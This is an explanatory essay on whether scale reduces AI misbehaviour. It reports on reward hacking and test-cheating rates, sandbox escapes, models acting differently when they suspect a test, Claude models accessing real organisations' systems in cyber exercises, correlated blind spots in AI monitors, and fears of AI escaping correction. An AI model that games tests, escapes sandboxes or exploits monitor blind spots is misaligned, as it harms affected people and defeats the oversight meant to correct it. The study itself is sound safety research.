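The erratic share of a model's error can rise even as the model becomes less erratic overall. In an invented example, a small model has a squared bias of 4 and a variance of 4, and a larger one has a squared bias of 0.5 and a variance of 1.5. Incoherence, the share of error that comes from variance, rises from 50% to 75%, although the larger model has both lower bias and lower variance. In a simplified experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained networks to imitate a program that searches for the lowest point of a mathematical function. Larger networks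 reduced their bias faster than their variance, so they learned what to aim for sooner than they learned to pursue it steadily.

Hägele and colleagues conclude that advanced AI is more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to consistently pursue a wrong goal. This seems to conflict with Højmark and colleagues' results, but the two studies used different kinds of task. Hägele and colleagues chose tasks with clear correct answers, where they saw no meaningful difference between what the tests rewarded and what people wanted. They warn that where training rewards the wrong thing, bias could become the main source of error as models improve, because greater capability reduces all the other errors.

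Averaging ten answers cuts the variance tenfold but doesn't reduce the bias, and an agent acting in the world often gets only one attempt. Current misbehaviour seems to involve both variance and bias. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes it as still somewhat incoherent, but increasingly like a consistent effort to score well, for example by writing the expected test results directly into a program.

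### Recent improvements and their causes

Some kinds of misbehaviour have become much rarer in tests. Kovacs (2026) reports in *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* that Anthropic found its November model, Mythos 5.2, less likely to break out of a sandbox, a closed environment for running a model safely. In a deliberately weakened sandbox, Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside in 39% of scenarios, compared with 3.1% for Mythos 5.2, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026).

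Claude Opus 5.5, which Anthropic ranks below Mythos 5.2, did almost as well, at 3.3%, so size doesn't explain this fall. Both newer models' results are far from Mythos 5's, so the likelier cause is something about the newer training. Outsiders can't tell how much of that training was safety training.

Differences between companies are just as large. The security startup Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) reports how often agents cheated in 25 scenarios:

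| Model | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Grok 4.7 | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

Size may account for part of this range, since Google uses the name Flash for its smaller models. But the two Gemini models also belong to different generations and may have had different safety training, so the ranking alone isn't enough to isolate the effect of size.

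Controlled experiments give a better indication. Jagadeesh and colleagues reduced a model's cheating by changing 5% of its training data, while keeping its size and the computing power the same. In the o3 run, by contrast, more training without any safety component made the model more inclined to follow the grader. Both results suggest that what training rewards matters more than how much training there is. Size could still amplify the effect, since larger chat models seemed to gain more from safety training in Howe and colleagues' tests. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists the possibility that a model's tendencies could change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its assessment.

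### Models that suspect a test

A low rate of misbehaviour in a test predicts a low rate in use only if the model acts the same way in both. Recent models often notice that they may be in a test. The UK government's AI Security Institute, which evaluates advanced models, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 considered this possibility in 96% of cases in an alignment evaluation.

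A model that notices it is being tested doesn't necessarily behave differently. Anthropic has tried to measure how often it does by having an investigator with access to the model's internal activity review transcripts. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that awareness of a test appeared to shape a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts for Mythos 5.2, and in 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic says little about whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

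Without that information, even a very low score permits a wide range of conclusions. If a model suspects a test in a share a of cases, and misbehaves at rate s when it is suspicious and u when it isn't, then:

measured rate = a · s + (1 − a) · u

Suppose the measured rate of misbehaviour is 3.1% and the model never misbehaves when suspicious. If it is suspicious in 43% of cases, its rate in the remaining cases is 5.4%. If it is suspicious in 96%, the rate could be as high as 78%. These are upper limits that combine figures from different tests, so they don't estimate how Mythos 5.2 behaves in use. They do show that a test is much less informative when the model is suspicious in almost every case. Looking only at the unsuspicious cases then helps little, because 1,000 cases would include only about 40 of them. By the rule of three, 40 cases without misbehaviour are compatible with a rate of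 about 7%.

The same problem arises here as with the coin at the end of the level. If a grader scores every training episode, a model that always behaves well earns the same reward as one that behaves well only when observed. More episodes of the same kind can't separate the two, and a more capable model is better at recognising when it is being observed. A model could still learn to behave well in general, just as an agent trained on the original levels might happen to learn to look for the coin, but nobody could tell from its scores which disposition it had learned.

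Models can also behave worse when they believe they are being tested, because a harmful action seems harmless in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The exercise developers had told the models they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic later searched about 481 million transcripts from tests, training and internal logs and found no other case as serious.

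Another incident happened in a UK AI Security Institute test with intentional internet access, where Mythos 5 was asked to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The usual safeguards against cyberattacks were switched off, so this rate doesn't apply to the public version. In August, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1, published on 1 September, gives the incidents in cybersecurity tests as the reason.

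## What each answer implies for alignment strategies

No developer can train or test a model in every situation it will meet. Most plans for aligning AI therefore depend on behaviour carrying over from training to other situations. These plans differ in what has to carry over, so scale could help some of them more than others.

### What has to carry over

The most direct strategy is to train a model on examples of good conduct, or on written principles, and rely on it to behave well elsewhere. The model must then recognise that a principle applies in an unfamiliar case and act on it. Suppose a chatbot has learned in thousands of conversations to admit its mistakes. If it later runs a company's backups and one fails, it must recognise that quietly rerunning the backup would hide a mistake. It must then report the failure even though nobody is likely to find out.

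Another strategy deals with work that people can't judge. A person can check a ten-line program but perhaps not a million-line one, so people give feedback on what they can check and rely on the model to meet the same standard on the rest. OpenAI researchers proposed a way to study this in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), with a weak model in place of the human. They trained a strong model on the weak model's labels, mistakes included, and measured how much of the difference between the two it made up:

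performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

The ceiling is the strong model's score after training on correct labels. If the supervisor scores 60%, the student 80% and the ceiling is 90%, the student has recovered two-thirds of the gap between supervisor and ceiling. GPT-4 learned from a model at about the level of GPT-2 and came close to GPT-3.5's level on language tasks when training also reinforced its own confident answers. It recovered much less of the gap when predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, the task closest to alignment. The strategy works only if the student learns the standard the supervisor was trying to apply, and not the supervisor's mistakes.

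*Learned monitors* are models that review another model's actions, written reasoning or internal activity and flag what looks dangerous. They learn from misbehaviour already found or staged, so they have to generalise to kinds that nobody has seen, often in newer models. The monitored model may also be trying to avoid detection, in which case the monitor's average accuracy is a poor guide to how well it will do.

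### If scale closes the gap

If scale alone closed the gap in competence, models would apply their principles more accurately, monitors would detect unfamiliar forms of misbehaviour, and misunderstandings would rarely cause accidents. But a model can be competent in a new situation and still pursue an unintended aim, as the game-playing agent did when it skilfully ran past the coin. Similarly, the chatbot in charge of backups would always correctly identify when it was hiding a mistake, but it might still hide it.

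A strong student may likewise learn to predict what its weak supervisor will approve, which is a form of reward-seeking. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) gives a theoretical reason to doubt that a larger student would solve this, because it traces the main limits to the weak supervisor and the training objective. It proves that, in one setting and under certain assumptions, the student outperforms its supervisor by at least as much as the two disagree. A student that reproduces every weak label has no advantage over its supervisor, so training too long on those labels can make the student worse.

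The supervisor may also be outside its own training distribution, where its labels are less reliable. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) proposes using several weak supervisors and identifying the reliable ones. This seems sensible, but it can't help much when they all misjudge a situation.

Greater competence would also remove the main reason for thinking that current models are safe. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, examined Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The reviewers guessed that the claim was right, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling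 out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The review was fairly brief and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed it but removed nothing. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more access and covered a different danger. It agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research. If the risk is low because the models' capabilities are limited, then the more scaling improves those capabilities, the sooner developers will need another reason to believe the risk is low.

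### If failures fall slowly

If a model does something seriously harmful in one use in a million, and people use it a billion times a day, it will cause 1,000 serious failures a day. If its failure rate falls as data grows with an exponent of 0.30, like that of the slowly improving system in the invented table, reducing this to one failure a day would take ten billion times as much data.

This gets worse as use grows. If the developer multiplies both its data and its number of users by ten, the failure rate halves but failures rise to about 5,000 a day. With any exponent below 1, failures increase whenever use grows as fast as the data.

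Whether 1,000 failures a day is tolerable depends on the harm they cause. If each harms one person, society can compensate the victims and weigh the harm against the benefits, as it does with medicines and cars. If one failure in 100,000 causes large-scale, irreversible damage, the first such failure will happen after about 100 days on average.

A monitor that catches 99% of the failures would miss ten a day. If it also flagged one harmless use in 1,000, it would raise about a million false alarms a day, and only about one alarm in 1,000 would be real. For half of the alarms to be real, the monitor could flag only about one harmless use in a million, so it would have to be about as reliable as the model it monitors.

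### Predicting failures too rare to see

A developer in this position needs to know how common a failure will be before a billion people encounter it. By the rule of three, showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million trials without a failure. Searching for failures takes less work, but as *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out, finding one proves only that it can happen, not how often it will.

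Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, found a way to forecast failures from tests in which none occurs. A language model's answers vary, so even a query that it nearly always refuses has some probability of getting a harmful answer. Jones and colleagues estimate this *elicitation probability* for each query in a small test. They then take the ten highest values and extrapolate how the highest one grows as the number of queries increases:

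−ln Q(n) = C / n^k

About one query in n has an elicitation probability above Q(n), and C and k are fitted constants. In the invented example below, each tenfold increase in queries multiplies −ln Q by 0.7.

| Number of queries | −ln Q | Chance of a harmful answer to the riskiest query |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 1 in 22,000 |
| 1,000 | 7 | 1 in 1,100 |
| 10,000 | 4.9 | 1 in 134 |
| 100,000 | 3.4 | 1 in 31 |
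| 1,000,000 | 2.4 | 1 in 11 |

A developer who asked each of the first 1,000 queries once would almost certainly see nothing wrong. But the developer could still tell from the first two rows that a much larger deployment will include some queries that fairly often get a harmful answer.

The researchers tested the method on requests for instructions to make dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk of the riskiest query among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across their wider range of tests, 72% of forecasts were that close. The method was also fairly accurate at forecasting the highest probability of a power-seeking answer across a large number of system prompts, but the questions were multiple-choice, and the model might act differently in practice.

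Tenfold errors matter less here than elsewhere, because the aim is to tell a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-thousand one. A bigger limitation is that Jones and colleagues drew the test and deployment queries from the same distribution, and their deployments were at most about 1,000 times as large as the tests. Their suggestion that reaching billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation is optimistic, because fitted laws have often changed slope over such distances.

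*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) similarly uses estimates for each query to forecast the risk from queries outside the test set. The chance that at least one query exceeds a given risk level follows the same formula as pass@k, so a type of query that makes up 1 in 10,000 has a 63% chance of appearing in the first 10,000 queries.

In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe a later OpenAI method that takes real conversations with an earlier model, cuts them off after a user's message and has the new model write the next reply. They checked the method's forecasts of misbehaviour rates against about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the true rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time.

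It was less good at predicting exact rates. For GPT-5.4, it did no better overall than assuming that every rate would stay the same. Its worst forecast was for how often a model would use its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of that error came from differences between the simulation and the real product, which engineers may be able to fix.

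The method also makes models less likely to suspect that they are being tested. A detector classified at least 98.9% of transcripts from each kind of traditional test as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. But as Williams and colleagues recognise, a catastrophic failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a simulation of one million. Old conversations also can't reveal what a model will do with abilities or tools that its predecessor lacked.

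### If failures stop at a floor

If the failure rate has a floor, the developer has to accept a known rate of failure and limit the harm. The simplest way to do that is to limit use. With a floor of one serious failure in a million uses, a developer that will tolerate one a year can allow about 2,700 uses a day. The developer can also restrict the system to tasks on which it has a long record, as Waymo did when it withdrew its cars from freeways. This is harder with a general-purpose chatbot, because its users decide what to ask.

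A system can also abstain when it is unsure. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of tasks and hands the 5% it is least sure of to a person. If those tasks contain nine-tenths of its failures, its failure rate on the rest falls to about 0.1%. If its uncertainty is unrelated to its mistakes, the rate stays at 1%. Current language models are too close to the second case, since they seldom decline the easy questions they get wrong. Better calibration would help with mistakes caused by a lack of ability, but there is no reason to expect high uncertainty when a model competently pursues the wrong aim.

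Developers can put several imperfect checks in a row, so that a dangerous action does harm only if it gets past all of them. If each check misses 1% of dangerous actions, independently of the others, three checks together miss one in a million. This calculation doesn't hold when the checks tend to miss the same actions. The table compares independent checks with checks that all miss the same 0.1% of dangerous actions and each independently miss 1% of the rest. Each individual check has the same miss rate in both columns.

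| Number of checks | Missed per million, independent | Missed per million, shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11,000 | 11,000 |
| 2 | 121 | 1,100 |
| 3 | 1.3 | 1,001 |
| 4 | 0.015 | 1,000 |

If the checks share a blind spot, the third and fourth are practically useless. An opponent would target that blind spot, so the true failure rate under attack could be far higher.

AI monitors do tend to make the same mistakes. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) had 15 open models judge the same factual claims and found a correlation of 0.25 between the errors of different models. For two monitors that each miss a share q of dangerous actions, with a correlation ρ between their errors:

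both miss = q^2 + ρ · q(1 − q)

If q is 1% and ρ is 0.25, both miss the same 0.26% of dangerous actions, 26 times as many as if their misses were independent. This is only an indication, because mistakes about facts may be more or less correlated than mistakes about dangerous actions.

Reading a model's internal activity doesn't avoid the problem. The same study trained probes, simple classifiers that use this activity to judge whether a claim is true. Pairs of probes wrongly agreed on 9.1% of false claims, compared with 13.3% for the models' written answers. The rate was lower because each probe was more accurate, but the probes' errors had a correlation of 0.28, at least as high as for the written answers.

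Buying monitors from different companies helps less than one might expect. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models' errors were more correlated when the models shared a developer or base architecture, but also when they were individually accurate. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) considers different makers and architectures weak evidence that models fail independently. Knight and Leveson found a similar problem in the 1980s, when programs written separately to the same specification often failed on the same inputs. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) describes a repeat of their experiment with coding agents, which again found many shared failures. It also cites a study in which a majority vote among five AI-written programs gave less than half of the improvement that independent failures would have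 allowed.

Scale may make AI monitors more likely to miss the same dangerous actions. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found that models' mistakes become more alike as their capabilities rise, even after allowing for their higher accuracy. In an extreme hypothetical case, two monitors each miss 10% of dangerous actions, and their misses have a correlation of 0.1, so 1.9% of dangerous actions get past both. If larger versions each miss only 5% but their misses have a correlation of 0.5, 2.6% get past both, even though each monitor is more accurate.

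Combining different kinds of checks is more promising. A monitor may misjudge what an agent intends, but a computer without a network connection can't send anything out, even if the monitor is wrong. Yet different kinds of checks can still fail together. In the exercises where Claude models broke into real systems, a configuration error connected the models to the internet, which meant they were no longer in a closed simulation. The same error therefore removed both the physical barrier and the models' reason for caution. *Reliable Agentic Data Systems* (2026) lists as an open question whether the safeguards around AI agents fail independently enough to give real assurance.

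### Whether AI can improve the way cars did

Self-driving cars became safer without anyone predicting all their failures. Waymo's cars drove into closed lanes and past school buses, people noticed, and the company changed the software, sometimes more than once. This worked because each failure was survivable, the fleet grew gradually, and people roughly agreed on what counted as harm. Crashes per mile may be a crude measure, but people can compare it with the rate for human drivers.

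AI companies have so far been able to learn from failures in the same way. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the summer's incidents to weak operational security and two faults in the models, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier models, but as with Waymo and school buses, knowing about them wasn't enough to remove them. Cotra notes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic have since reported slowing reinforcement learning to improve safety.

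The comparison fails for a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to correct the system. A car crash involves a few people, and investigators can study its causes afterward. If an AI system gained lasting control over its own operation, people could no longer learn from such failures and correct them. A new model can also reach a billion uses in days, which exposes common faults sooner than any taxi fleet could but leaves less time to respond.

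There is also no agreed measure of harm. Cotra observes that there is no settled way to measure whether AI systems might undermine human control, and that it's hard to tell whether models have just learned to game the alignment benchmarks. Without a measure like crashes per mile, neither a company nor anyone outside it can show whether the risk is falling.

But language models are easier to test in simulation than self-driving cars, because they mostly deal with text, which another model can imitate. A developer can run millions of these simulations without anyone getting hurt. *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) reports that simulated driving tests take a lot of effort for each fault they reveal, and tries to reduce that effort by searching near moments when the car almost failed. For language models, Williams and colleagues had a model stand in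 for the tools that coding agents use, and gave it the original transcript, the code and records of earlier tool responses. A second model asked to pick out the real transcript chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. When the simulator didn't have those materials, the second model chose the simulated transcript only 11.6% of the time.

AI can also search for failures in more records than any human team could read. In Anthropic's scan of about 481 million transcripts, an automated filter picked out 9.2 million, which Claude then reviewed. An earlier, smaller search by AI agents had missed a set of transcripts that included one of the four incidents, and staff found it only while assembling material for METR. Searching at this scale is an advantage over driving, but a Claude reviewer may well have the same blind spots as the Claude it checks.

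The optimists' best argument is that models' good behavior has already carried over beyond training much further than many people expected. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025). If he had to choose between what Claude 3 Opus and an average person would each want after ideal reflection, he would find it a close call and probably pick Claude. Anthropic argues more formally in its risk report that hidden, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely in its July models. It bases this on experience with earlier models, experiments with deliberately bad training, the way it trained these models and the results of alignment tests. On this view, a developer that keeps testing and correcting its models will find each new problem while it is still small.

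Those four lines of evidence aren't fully independent. If models behave better when they suspect a test, the results for both earlier and current models could be misleading for the same reason. METR (2026) had already raised this concern about Anthropic's alignment tests in its March review of the company's sabotage report.

Hubinger himself is very worried about future models, and the sceptics' strongest argument concerns the shift from current models to future ones. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, expects that within a couple of years there may be AI agents smarter than any human, with aims that differ from their overseers' and abilities that nobody can effectively constrain. Success with today's models would then be evidence from the wrong distribution, since none of them has had a realistic chance of escaping correction. Mowshowitz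 (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thinks the disagreement depends on whether Anthropic's approaches can solve the problem. If solving it mainly takes care and good operations, the company can probably manage, but if it takes much more, the outlook is grim for everyone.

METR's review supports the sceptics on this point. If current models are safe mainly because they are too weak to cause a catastrophe, their record is weak evidence of what stronger ones will do. Better evidence would come from capable models that believed they had a real opportunity to do serious harm and didn't take it. Simulations that models can't tell from real use are a promising way to collect this evidence, but someone would have to invent the opportunity for harm, because no past transcript contains one.
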